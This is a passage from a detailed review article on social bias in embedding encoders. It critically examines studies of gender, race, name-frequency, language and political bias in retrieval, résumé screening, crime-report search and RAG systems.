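
Uriot used the LLMs' last-token representations, without retraining the models. The test texts were short requests such as "I want to find information about a person. This person's profession is nurse." The tests paired gender with occupations, age with character traits, and wealth with ethnic groups.

One of the two measures adapts the gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Uriot took 20 pairs of female and male words, found the directions along which the differences within pairs varied most, and kept the one that best separated the female words from the male ones. The AUC measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen male word lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen female word. It is 0.5 for a useless direction and 1 for a perfect one, and Uriot treats a direction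 with an AUC below 0.8 as unreliable. Ten volunteers rated the occupations from 0 (female) to 1 (male), and the bias score is the correlation between their ratings and the occupations' positions along the direction.

The other measure is a simplified WEAT. It compares a sentence about each of 48 occupations with 20 female words and 20 male words. The score is the share of occupations whose sentence is closer on average to the words for the stereotypical gender. Uriot lists 18 of the occupations as stereotypically female and 30 as stereotypically male.

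On this second measure, nine encoders placed at least 45 of the 48 occupations on the stereotypical side. They were the eight with the highest MTEB ranks and Sentence-T5-XL, which ranked only 116th. The same nine scored between 0.55 and 0.96 for age and between 0.59 and 0.76 for wealth. The wealth test is the least convincing of the three because it depends on Uriot's division of ethnic groups into poor and wealthy, which puts Kurdish, Tibetan and Latino people on the wealthy side.

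Across models, bias correlated with MTEB rank at 0.79 on the first measure and 0.77 on the second, and AUC correlated with rank at 0.76. Six of the models have no rank, so these correlations presumably cover only the other 13. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. The ranks also fall into two groups, with nine encoders between 3rd and 54th place and four between 116th and 134th. In effect, the correlation compares nine recent encoders with four older and mostly smaller ones. The two groups differ in size, training data and base model, and any of those differences could explain the correlation.

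### Does training create the bias or reveal it?

The raw LLMs showed little bias as a group, but their AUC was also low, meaning that their vectors hardly separated "she" from "he". For this reason, Uriot warns against calling them unbiased. Contrastive training may have created the bias, in which case the base models had fairly little of it and the stereotypes came from the training pairs. It may instead have revealed stereotypes already present in the hidden states, which a cosine test could not find because the raw vectors were too badly organised.

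Judging by Uriot's results, the test seems to have been partly at fault. Four models near the bottom of the list all scored 0.38 on gender, which is the score (18 out of 48) a model gets if it places every occupation, from nurse to miner, closer to the female words. These four placed every occupation closer to the female words even when the text added "This person is a man." For some reason, their vectors favour the female list whatever the sentence, so their score is almost useless as a measure of stereotyping, even though it looks like a slight lean against the stereotype.

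This kind of lean can hide a real stereotype. Suppose "nurse" is 0.03 closer to the female words and "engineer" is 0.03 closer to the male words. If every sentence gets an extra 0.05 of similarity to the female words, "nurse" leans female by 0.08 and "engineer" leans female by 0.02. The gap between the two is still 0.06, but both now count as female. Training that removed the extra 0.05 would sharply raise the count of stereotypical occupations without changing the model's associations with either job. The original WEAT effect size avoids this problem because it compares the occupations with one another, so the extra 0.05 cancels.

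Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Bias in Text Embedding Models*. They measured how much closer nearly 60 job titles were to "woman" than to "man", and to "girl" than to "boy", in nine models, most of them commercial encoders. The one raw LLM, Llama 2 70B, placed every job closer to the female words. "Construction worker", "supervisor" and "guidance counselor" leaned female most strongly, and "boss", "cook" and "baker" least. This order doesn't match any familiar stereotype, and may have more to do with the length of the job titles. OpenAI's ada-002 encoder also leaned female for most jobs, but its order followed a recognisable stereotype, with "homemaker", "socialite" and "nurse" at the female end and "manager" at the other.

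The study does not show that training added the stereotype, because ada-002 is not a converted Llama and the study does not compare any encoder with its own base model. Scores ran from about −0.02 to 0.02 for Voyage AI's encoder and from about −0.2 to 0.5 for an encoder made from DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Rakivnenko and colleagues conclude that some models are far more biased than others, but raw cosine gaps are not comparable between model families. Even the direction of the bias could depend on the choice of words. In Cohere's encoder, "lawyer" was closer to "man" than to "woman", but closer to "girl" than to "boy".

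Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence about the base models in *Profiling Bias in LLMs*. They examined the hidden states of twelve language models, including Llama 3, Gemma, OLMo and the older BERT and GPT-2. They looked for two dimensions that psychologists use to describe stereotypes, warmth (sociability and morality) and competence (ability and agency). For each dimension, they averaged the vectors of words from the high end (such as "friendliness") and those from the low end (such as "unfriendly"), and used the difference between the two averages as an axis. They then placed 100 common women's names and 100 common men's names on both axes, using neutral sentences such as "This is Mary."

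All twelve models showed a statistically significant difference between the two sets of names. Women's names were generally closer to warmth and men's names closer to competence, as in studies of people. The exceptions were GPT-Neo, a small model in which women's names were closer to both, and OLMo, whose difference in competence was not significant. The kind of model that developers convert into encoders therefore has stereotypes in its hidden states before any contrastive training.

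The study also shows how a poorly centred space can hide information. To check the axes, Schuster and colleagues predicted whether further words belonged at the high or low end, with zero as the dividing line. For competence, GPT-Neo was right only 33% of the time, worse than guessing. When they moved the dividing line to the average of all the words, its accuracy rose to 71%. The model had represented competence reasonably well, but nearly all of its values were shifted to one side.

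Contrastive training is known to correct this sort of distortion. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021), which introduced an influential method for training sentence encoders, showed mathematically and in experiments that the contrastive loss spreads a pretrained model's crowded vectors more evenly. This supports the view that conversion reveals bias, but it doesn't establish how much of the final bias was already there. Schuster's group averaged the hidden states over all layers, while an encoder typically uses only the last layer at the last token. A stereotype elsewhere in the network might reach the encoder's vector only if training carries it there, and in that case revealing bias would be hard to distinguish from adding it in practice.

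Training pairs can introduce bias even without a base model. CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, mostly start contrastive training from random weights. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models. The choice of training dataset was the strongest predictor of bias, while network design made little difference. But CLIP datasets have between 12 million and 5 billion pairs, while Lin and colleagues used 1.5 million examples to convert their models, so a short conversion has much less opportunity to introduce new associations.

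Ghate and colleagues also tested harmless associations, which Uriot did not. Better models more strongly associated pleasantness with flowers over insects (a correlation of 0.56 with performance) and with musical instruments over weapons (0.78). The link between quality and bias may therefore partly reflect a link between quality and associations in general. But although people tend to associate women with pleasantness more than they do men, better CLIP models leaned towards men, with correlations of −0.51 and −0.27 in two of the settings. Improving a model evidently does not strengthen every human association, so general quality can't be the full explanation.

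### Telling an encoder that the gender is unknown

Uriot also tried to remove bias by adding a sentence to the text, such as "This person's gender is unknown" after "This person's profession is nurse." If an encoder represented the meaning of the added sentence, "nurse" should move away from the female words and "miner" away from the male ones. For comparison, other versions stated that the person was a woman or a man.

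The stronger encoders handled the definite statements well. When the text said that the person was a man, nearly all of them placed every occupation closer to the male words. The neutral statement worked much less well. No model came close to an even split, and only the encoders mxbai-embed-large and UAE-Large and the raw Gemma 2 seemed to respond to its meaning at all.

Many vectors moved towards the group that is usually the target of discrimination instead of becoming neutral, which Uriot calls over-compensation. With the added sentence, seven models placed all 48 occupations closer to the female words, though four of them probably did so without it too. The effect is clearer for wealth. When the text said that a person's social status was unknown, 12 models placed all 34 ethnic groups closer to words for poverty, and five of those models were among the nine most gender-biased encoders.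 "Unknown" may itself suggest low status, in which case the encoders were responding to the word's associations and ignoring the logic of the sentence.

A small retrieval test shows how this could affect search results. Uriot wrote five sentences about senior military officers, each in a female, a male and a neutral version, and added five unrelated sentences. For a query about a high-ranking person in the army, UAE-Large ranked every male version above the matching female one. The top ten still contained three male and three female sentences, because both versions of the best-matching sentences ranked high enough to be included. When the query added that the person's gender was not known, the female sentences ranked highest on average.

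Uriot's remedy was to run two searches. The system takes the top ten results for a query about a woman, then runs the same query about a man and keeps every result down to whichever of those ten ranks lowest in the second search. In the test, this returned all 15 relevant sentences and none of the unrelated ones. The operator must know in advance which bias to correct for, and the test's 20 sentences are far too few to show how the method would perform in a large collection.

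Chatbots easily handle sentences such as "gender is unknown", but Uriot's data don't show this ability carrying over from a base model to its encoder's vectors. However, only one of the 13 encoders came from a decoder-only model, and the encoders of 2026 may do better.

### What retraining does to gender information

Evidence about retraining itself comes mostly from BERT-type models. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) used probing, which involved training small classifiers on the hidden states of each layer to predict the gender of the person in a biography from the Bias-in-Bios dataset.

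A probe's accuracy doesn't reliably show whether vectors encode gender, because a classifier with enough training can sometimes extract labels from random vectors. The study therefore measured how efficiently the probe learns. Suppose one person wants to send another the gender label of every biography, and both already have the vectors. If the vectors carry no information about gender, each label takes one bit to send. If they do carry such information, the probe can predict most labels after seeing a few, so the sender needs far fewer bits. At the last layer of BERT-base, the vectors shortened the message about 23-fold, to roughly 0.04 bits per label.

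In all the models, gender information was weak in the middle layers and strongest in the last layer, from which an encoder takes its vector. One of them, Jina Embeddings, is a text encoder used for retrieval, so retrieval training evidently does not necessarily remove gender information. The study did not include an unconverted version of Jina for comparison.

When the researchers fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to predict people's occupations, gender information fell sharply, especially in the last layers. It often ended up lower than in a network fine-tuned the same way from random weights. This is the clearest evidence that retraining can remove gender information, but it may not apply to encoders. The classifier could discard whatever did not help it choose among 28 occupations, whereas an encoder has to match texts on any subject, and gender is sometimes a useful cue.

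Zakizadeh and Pilehvar define a layer as biased when gender is much easier to extract from it than from a random network. By that definition, any encoder that can tell a biography of a woman from one of a man is biased, even if it ranks them equally for every job. Their results therefore concern gender information that could lead to biased rankings.

The before-and-after comparison in *IndiCASA* (2025) is similarly limited, because its encoder was trained to recognise stereotypes, which is not the same as favouring them. The encoder learned contrastively to tell stereotypical sentences about Indian social groups from anti-stereotypical ones. For caste, the two kinds of sentence were mixed together in the vector space before training and formed separate clusters afterwards; the encoder did less well on religion. Contrastive training can therefore make stereotypes much more prominent in the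 vectors when the training pairs are designed to do so.

Studies differ on whether a pretrained model's bias survives fine-tuning for a new task. Steed et al. (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found that reducing the bias in language models before fine-tuning them on two classification tasks did little to make the resulting classifiers fairer. Biases in the fine-tuning data explained the outcome better. Pretraining still mattered, because simple corrections to the fine-tuning data did not work on a pretrained model. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), by contrast, found that a pretrained model's biases tend to remain even when the fine-tuning data is free of them.

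For generative models, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) found a high correlation between a model's gender bias before and after adaptation to a task. However, the adaptation consisted only of prompting, which doesn't change the weights, so the bias was unlikely to vanish. The paper leaves LoRA, which Lin's and Su's groups used for conversion, to future work.

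The closest experiment in search to a test of whether models inherit bias from pretraining predates LLM-based encoders. In *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020) trained four neural ranking models on the same search data, once starting from pretrained GloVe vectors and once from random ones. They ran 1,765 queries that did not mention gender and measured how much more often male words than female words appeared in the top results. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the version with pretrained vectors was at least as skewed towards men. For the top five results of one ranker, PACRR, the skew was 0.102 with GloVe and 0.085 without it.

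Since only the starting vectors differed, the extra skew must come from them in some way. But the 64 comparisons are not independent, because they apply 16 related measures to the same four pairs of rankers. The pretrained vectors also made the rankers better at finding relevant passages; PACRR's score for this rose from 0.228 to 0.242. Rekabsaz and Schedl therefore have the same problem as Uriot, because quality and measured bias rose together. Researchers could not simply repeat the experiment with an LLM-based encoder, because a large language model with random weights would learn very little from a few million training pairs. Swapping one pretrained base model for another would be more practical.

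### Where the gender signal enters

Looking inside an encoder may eventually help settle where its bias comes from. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, studied five small retrieval encoders using pairs of documents that differed only in gendered words. They ran both documents through each encoder, copied the internal values at one point from one run into the other, and measured how far the relevance score moved. If the score moves all the way to the other document's score, the copied values account for the whole difference.

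The difference was already present in the input embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before any processing. A few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in the last layers then carried it into the final vector. The same heads responded to words shared by the query and the document. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", for example, a document with the neutral word "partner" gained from matching the query as well as from any effect of gender. If relevance and gender share components, training that strengthens matching could also strengthen the gender signal, although Chen and colleagues did not test this.

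The results cover the five encoders but not the models they came from, so they cannot separate inherited differences from those learned during conversion. LoRA usually leaves the input embeddings untouched, so in an encoder converted this way, any gender signal that enters there would come from the base model. Conversion changes the later layers, which determine how much of that signal reaches the ranking.

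## How names, race and language change what is retrieved

Bias in the vectors affects people when it changes what a search returns. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested this for hiring with three encoders built from the same LLM, Mistral-7B. White names did better than Black names in 85.1% of their tests. But when they used rarer White names, Black names did better more often than White names.

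### The résumé audit

Two of the encoders, e5-mistral-7b-instruct (e5) and GritLM-7B, come directly from Mistral-7B. e5 was trained contrastively on a mixture of natural and machine-written data. GritLM-7B was trained without machine-written data, and it learned to generate text as well as produce vectors. The third encoder, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, is e5 after a further round of contrastive training.

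Wilson and Caliskan collected 554 public résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including accountants, designers and secondary school teachers. They put a name at the top of each résumé, using 20 first names for each of four groups: Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The surname was always Williams, a name shared by roughly equal numbers of Black and White Americans. A control experiment used another 40 White names, making 120 in all.

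Wilson and Caliskan used each job description as a query and the 80 named versions of every résumé from the same occupation as the documents. They selected the top 10% of documents by cosine similarity, averaged over ten wordings of the instruction. If names made no difference, every group would make up an equal share of the selection. They used a chi-square test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, to determine whether the shares differed significantly. They ran one test for each combination of encoder and occupation, so each comparison below is based on 27 tests.

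| Comparison | First group ahead | Second group ahead | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| White women and White men | 25.9% | 18.5% | 55.6% |

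Black men did worst by a wide margin, which a comparison by race or gender alone would not reveal. The gender results are hard to reconcile, however. Men's names did better than women's names of the same race in only five tests for White names and four for Black names, but in 14 tests when Wilson and Caliskan combined the races. Each comparison had its own pool of résumés and its own top 10%, which might explain part of the discrepancy, but the overall advantage for men is less certain than the advantage for White names.

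Two of the percentages, 8.6% and 6.3%, can't be right, because with 27 tests every share should be a multiple of 3.7%. Black names came out ahead only with e5, and only for teachers and "miscellaneous managers", so the true counts are probably 23 tests for White names, two for Black names and two with no difference, which would make the last two shares 7.4% each. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), an article for the Brookings Institution, repeats the original figures. The error, if it is one, doesn't affect the conclusion.

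### How a small shift reorders a list

Names strongly affect text vectors. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) compares a short story with two others. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the story had a similarity score of 0.755 with one that had much the same plot but different character names, and 0.826 with one that had a different plot but the same name for its main character. Contrastive training may encourage this, since a shared name is good evidence that a question and a passage concern the same person. In résumé search, the applicant's name still changes the résumé's vector, even though it can't help match the résumé to a job description that names no applicant.

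A name can change which résumés are shortlisted by moving the vector only slightly. In Wilson and Caliskan's data, résumés from the right occupation scored only 0.0437 higher on average than résumés from the wrong one, and the differences among accountants competing for the same job are presumably smaller still. If the scores of the audit's 133 accountants were spread evenly over a range of 0.0437, neighbouring résumés would be about 0.0003 apart. A name that added 0.003 to a résumé's score would then lift it past nine others, in a pool where a 10% shortlist has only 13 places.

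The results for teachers show that names had a nontrivial effect in the audit. The audit used 20 teachers' résumés in 80 versions each, so the top 10% had 160 places. If names had hardly mattered, all the versions of the two best résumés would have filled those places, and the groups would have been equally represented. The groups' shares could differ only if some names lifted a weaker résumé above a stronger one.

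The percentages in the table don't show how large the bias is, because they count every statistically significant difference, however small. If each test pooled the selections for all the job descriptions in an occupation, as the design implies, the test for teachers covered 8,320 selections, enough to make a split of 51.1% to 48.9% significant. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes the "four-fifths rule" in United States employment guidelines, under which a selection procedure is suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. In the split above, the lower rate would be 96% of the higher one.

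The 8,320 selections are also not independent, since they all come from the same 20 résumés and 80 names. Yadav corrected this problem in the audit of encoders for job recommendation by treating the profession as the unit of analysis. In Wilson and Caliskan's audit, the natural unit would be the name. Each race has 40 names, so a few unusual ones could change a result.

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, applied the same chi-square measure to four commercial encoders. When they tested each job posting separately, an average of 3.66% of postings had significantly unequal shortlists. When they pooled the postings for each occupation, 30.68% of occupations did. They attribute most of the increase to the sensitivity of the measure rather than to any change in the rankings.

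### Name frequency and the reversed result

For the main experiment, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that appear about 5.5 times as often in text as the Black men's names, to match the ratio of White to Black people in the US population. They counted the names in Dolma, a public collection of about three trillion tokens, because Mistral-7B's training text is secret.

For the control, they replaced the White names with 40 rarer ones that were about as frequent as the Black men's names, and kept everything else the same. Black names were favored in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%, with no significant difference in the rest. Their Brookings article, which argues for stronger regulation of hiring software, omits this result.

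The frequency of a name might matter for two reasons. A model has seen a common name in many contexts, including text about most occupations, but its representation of a rare name depends on only a few. The tokenizer is also more likely to split a rare name into several pieces. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) examines the number of tokens in a first name as an influence on bias, alongside race and gender. An encoder could therefore give applicants with rare names lower scores without representing anything about race, and this would disadvantage Black applicants because their names are rarer on average.

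But among the names in the paper's appendix, the more common group did not always do better. The paper describes the Black women's names as roughly as frequent as the Black men's, yet the median Black woman's name appears about 500,000 times in Dolma and the median Black man's name about 1.8 million times. Black women's names still did better in two-thirds of the tests. In the control, the Black names as a whole were still rarer than the White names but did better.

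Swapping the names also changed more than their frequency. The rarer White names include Ethel, Mildred and Wilbert, which suggest an older person, and Scotty, Timmy and Donny, which are informal for a résumé. Several of the common ones, such as May, Hope and Grant, are ordinary words, so their counts overstate how often people have those names. The Black men's names include Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad, which may suggest religion or national origin as well as race. The control shows that the result depends heavily on the choice of names, but it doesn't show that frequency is the reason.

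In another experiment, Wilson and Caliskan cut the résumés down to a name and a job title. The share of tests in which White names came out ahead fell from 85.1% to 62.9%, while the share for Black names rose to 33.3%. The share for female names also rose, from 11.1% to 33.3%, and the share for male names did not change. This doesn't fit the paper's suggestion that the encoders treat White and male identities as a default, because a simple preference for White and male names should have become clearer once other content was removed.

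*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) tested ColBERTv2, an older BERT-type encoder that compares texts token by token instead of giving each one a single vector. Replacing one first name with another changed a profile's score by 11.4% on average, while substituting an invented string changed it by 13.7%. Kong then tried to predict each name's effect on part of the score from the effects of 59 other names. Race and gender explained about 11% of the variation, the letters in the name about 13%, and the two together about 19%. Names associated with a group tend to share spellings, so we also can't tell from these figures whether the model responds to race and gender or to spelling.

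The population-proportional names may still be the realistic choice. Employers receive applications under the names people actually have, and an applicant who misses a shortlist because of a rare name is no better off than one who misses it because of a name associated with Black people. The main experiment is therefore more relevant for estimating who would lose out in practice, but the control is better for working out why, since it at least tries to hold frequency constant.

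Even for the practical question, the main set is an approximation. A group's share of the population doesn't determine how common each of its names is, because many people in a small group could have the same few names. Wilson and Caliskan also chose the Black men's names for being distinctive, and many Black applicants have names that are equally common among White people. An employer could get a better estimate by using its own applicants' names.

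### What the audit implies about inheritance

All three encoders ranked White men's names above Black men's for every occupation. They may have inherited this preference from Mistral-7B, but Wilson and Caliskan did not test Mistral-7B itself or any encoder built from a different model. The shared result could equally come from similar training pairs or from some feature of the names that affects most encoders.

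Only e5 ever favoured Black names overall, and only GritLM ever favoured female names, which it did for engineers, marketing managers and sales workers. These two encoders started from the same weights, so their differences must come from their training.

SFR is a retrained e5, so comparing the two is closer to the before-and-after test needed to support claims about inheritance. For teachers and miscellaneous managers, e5 favoured Black names and SFR did not. Further contrastive training evidently removed or reversed the preference in those two cases. This is only limited evidence because the measure is so sensitive, but it suggests that an encoder's bias can change even when the model keeps most of what it learned.

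### Later audits of hiring encoders

Seshadri and colleagues tested encoders from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral, but did not say which base models the encoders came from. The study used 1,700 résumés, 154 job postings and 100 first names for each of the same four groups. Again, the favoured group depended on the encoder. In the top 10% of results from Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, White women were the largest group 48% of the time and Black men 4%. With mistral-embed, White men were the largest group 73% of the time and White women 5%.

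The study also changed the names on résumés that had reached a shortlist. For shortlists of five, 45.75% of the résumés dropped out. Changing the race of the name had almost the same effect as changing the gender. Swapping a name for another from the same group and frequency range, such as one White woman's name for another, caused about as many résumés to drop out. Much of what looks like racial or gender bias in such a test may therefore be a general sensitivity to small changes. Replacing line breaks with spaces pushed 73% of résumés out of mistral-embed's top five, more than any change of name did on average.

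General sensitivity can't fully explain these differences, because it should affect changes in both directions equally. With mistral-embed, 63% of the résumés in the top five dropped out when a male name became female, but only 28% did when a female name became male. Adding clubs, awards and volunteering that suggested a person's background raised the dropout rate by 16 percentage points for changes from White to Black, but by only 3 points for changes from Black to White. These cues would remain if an employer removed the names.

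The most relevant audit of recent LLM-based encoders covers gender and language. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, used Google's Gemini models to write 4,019 freelancer profiles in five languages. For 669 of them, they created a second version that differed only in gendered wording, such as pronouns, grammatical agreement and job titles. They then placed each version in the same pool of competing profiles and compared the two ranks. They describe two of the 11 encoders tested, Qwen3 Embedding and PPLX Embed, as LLM-based. Each has about 0.6 billion parameters.

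The twins hardly moved with any encoder in English and Dutch, but they moved a good deal in French, Spanish and German, where job titles and adjectives often have masculine and feminine forms. The first number in each cell below is the top-ten overlap, which is the share of cases where both twins reached the top ten, out of those where at least one did. The second is the direction of the shifts, from −1 if they all favour the masculine version to 1 if they all favour the feminine one.

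| Encoder | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.83, −0.22 | 0.80, −0.21 | 0.72, −0.46 |
| PPLX Embed | 0.54, −0.24 | 0.46, −0.11 | 0.73, −0.03 |
| E5 (base) | 0.20, −0.99 | 0.41, −0.98 | 0.25, −0.97 |
| Arctic Embed (v2, large) | 0.74, −0.04 | 0.53, 0.12 | 0.73, −0.10 |

The two LLM-based encoders leaned towards masculine wording much less than E5, an older encoder of the BERT type. But Arctic Embed, which is not LLM-based according to Jouanneau and colleagues, leaned about as little as PPLX and less than Qwen3, and was the best at finding relevant profiles. Building an encoder from an LLM therefore does not guarantee this bias, and it does not seem necessary for avoiding it. An audit limited to English would not have detected the bias.

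The test does not cover names or race, and only one person checked the twins. Yashwant's group, at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, also left out race but varied sex, age, place of residence, language and signs of disability for 100 invented candidates and five jobs. The changes in score and in who stayed on the shortlist were within the group's tolerances, but the results for how far candidates moved in the ranking were borderline. Nobody appears to have repeated Wilson and Caliskan's racial comparison on a current LLM-based encoder, so it is unclear whether the 2024 results still hold.

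### Racial descriptors in crime reports

A police report may state a person's race, which a name only hints at. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Embedding Models* (Dutta, ACL 2026) tested whether stating race changes how easily a search finds the report. An LLM wrote 50 short incident reports: 20 on violent crime, 20 on property crime and 10 on neutral matters such as witness statements. Each report had five versions, which described the person as White, Black, Asian or Hispanic, or gave no race. Dutta compared the versions with 20 queries such as "Who broke into a house?"

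The six encoders were OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and ada-002, Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, and three small open encoders with 22 to 110 million parameters. The open ones are far too small to be LLM-based in the sense used here, and Dutta does not identify the base models of the commercial ones, so the results concern encoders in general.

Calling the person White made no significant difference compared with leaving race out. Calling the person Black, Asian or Hispanic significantly lowered the similarity in reports of both property and violent crime. In neutral reports, the effect for "Black" was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A search for a burglar would therefore rank reports about non-White suspects slightly lower, which is not what a stereotype linking minorities with crime would produce. The average gap was larger for property crime (0.0126) than for neutral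 reports (0.0085) or violent crime (0.0062).

Dutta measures bias as the gap between the highest and lowest of the five average cosines. For violent crime, the gap ranged from 0.0036 for ada-002 to 0.0152 for one of the small encoders, and for property crime from 0.0043 for Cohere's encoder to 0.0240 for another small one. Because the five averages include the reports with no descriptor, part of the gap may come from adding any extra word. The null result for "White" suggests that extra length does not explain the whole gap, but testing a non-racial word such as "tall" would have been a better check.

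All the effects are negligible by the usual standard, under which a small effect starts at a Cohen's d of 0.2. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and the largest here was 0.068. This probably understates the effect in any one encoder, because the tests pooled all six and the spread therefore includes differences in their typical cosines that are unrelated to race.

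Dutta argues that even small effects matter because investigators look at only the first few results. The evidence is the average number of places between a report that states race and the same report without it, which ranged from 1.82 for text-embedding-3-small to 7.44 for ada-002. But each ranked list contained all five versions of every report. If those versions always stayed together in random order, any two would be two places apart on average, even though none had moved past a different report. The result for text-embedding-3-small is therefore about what one would expect if race made no practical difference. A distance of seven places does imply that versions moved past other reports, but the measure doesn't show whether stating race moved them up or down.

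Of the six encoders, ada-002 had the smallest average gap in cosine but the largest change in rank. A police force that chose an encoder by cosine gap alone would therefore get the one that changes rankings most. The cosines from ada-002 probably lie closer together than those from the other encoders, so a smaller gap spans more reports.

### Languages in long documents

An encoder can also favour some languages over others within a single document. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues, 2026) studies this with pages that contain several unrelated articles, as newspaper pages do. If the whole page has one vector, a reader can find an article only if that vector reflects it well enough.

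They built documents from three to six Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens each, in English, Chinese, German, Italian, Korean and Hindi. By putting the same articles in every possible order, they separated the effect of position from the effect of content. For each article, they measured the cosine between its own vector and the vector of the whole document. A fair encoder would give the same average at every position. The results for documents with three articles in the same language were:

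| Language | mGTE, first article | mGTE, third article | jina-v3, first article | jina-v3, third article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Chinese | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| German | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Italian | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Korean | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The first article dominated in both encoders, and in mGTE it dominated far more in the other four languages than in English or Chinese. A third article in Hindi was reflected much less in mGTE's vector than a third article in English. But this pattern changed with length, and with six Hindi articles the last three positions were no longer at a disadvantage.

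Mixing languages made the preference for English clearer. When all three articles in a document were German, mGTE's average was 0.94 for the first and 0.43 for the last. When English articles followed the German one, the averages were 0.72 and 0.66. Schuhmacher and colleagues then adjusted mGTE so that the token it uses for the document's vector drew equally on all parts of the text. Later English articles then had more influence than a first article in another language, which showed that the advantage of coming first had been hiding part of the preference for English.

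The paper concludes that encoders under-represent lower-resource languages, meaning those with less text available for training. There is strong evidence that the encoders prefer English, but weaker evidence for this broader claim. The amount of available text can't be the only factor, because German and Italian, which the paper counts as high-resource, did about as badly as Korean and Hindi in mGTE, and German did worst of all in jina-v3.

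Neither mGTE nor jina-v3 is LLM-based, and the study leaves encoders made from decoder-only models for later work. Those could behave quite differently if they use causal attention and take the document's vector from its last token. The study also did not run searches, so it does not show how often a reader would fail to find the Hindi article.

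## How encoder bias reaches generated answers and recommendations

When people search directly, they see the biased ranking itself. In a RAG system, a language model writes the answer, and its own biases may strengthen or cancel the encoder's. A recommender usually combines text vectors with records of what people have clicked or bought. In both cases, the effect of the encoder's bias depends on the rest of the system.

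### One bias score for every part of a RAG system

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured the encoder, the language model and the complete system on the same scale. They adapted rank bias, the kind of measure Rekabsaz and Schedl had applied to search results. Each document or answer gets two marks, b₁ and b₂. The first is 1 if the text concerns one group and 0 if it doesn't, and the second does the same for the opposing group. The bias score is the average difference:

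b = average of (b₁ − b₂)

In the gender test, women are the first group, so a score of −1 means every text is about a man. If 100 answers name 76 men and 24 women, the score is −0.52. In the political test, −1 means entirely liberal and 1 means entirely conservative.

The encoder's score, E, is based on the single highest-ranked document for each question. The language model's score, L, is based on its answers without any document, and the system's score, R, is based on the answers the model gives when it has that document. Each of the 145 gender questions asks for a public figure, such as a famous athlete, and has both male and female correct answers. Each of the 200 political questions offers a choice between a liberal and a conservative answer.

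This score measures overall balance, not stereotyping, so a system that named a man for every physics question and a woman for every dance question could score 0.

The main encoder, GTE-base, has 109 million parameters and is of the BERT type, so the results do not come from an LLM-based encoder. It scored −0.25 on gender and −0.43 on politics. These figures include the bias of the document collection, because an encoder can only return what is there. The language models and complete systems scored as follows:

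| Language model | Gender, alone | Gender, with retrieval | Politics, alone | Politics, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.52 | −0.62 | −0.85 | −0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.61 | −0.56 | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.57 | −0.64 | −0.81 | −0.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.53 | −0.51 | −0.14 | −0.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.51 | −0.52 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.67 | −0.66 | −0.81 | −0.52 |

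Retrieval made Llama 8B's answers more male but less liberal. Across the six models, the gender skew grew in three and shrank in three, by at most 0.10. A change of 0.10 is about seven of the 145 answers switching from a woman to a man, so even the largest change may not mean much. Political skew changed more in the four strongly liberal models, which moved towards the centre by 0.29 to 0.39. The two Gemma models, which started near the centre, moved slightly to the left.

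### How much of the encoder's bias gets through

To test how the encoder affects the system, Kim and colleagues retrained GTE-base 120 times, 60 for each task. They used contrastive training, with texts about women or texts with conservative views as the matches, and texts about men or texts with liberal views as the non-matches. The runs differed in length, learning rate and how much of the network they changed. For each task, they then picked 20 encoders that covered the full range of bias and connected each one to each of the six language models.

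The system's score rose in a roughly straight line with the encoder's:

R = s·E + L + noise

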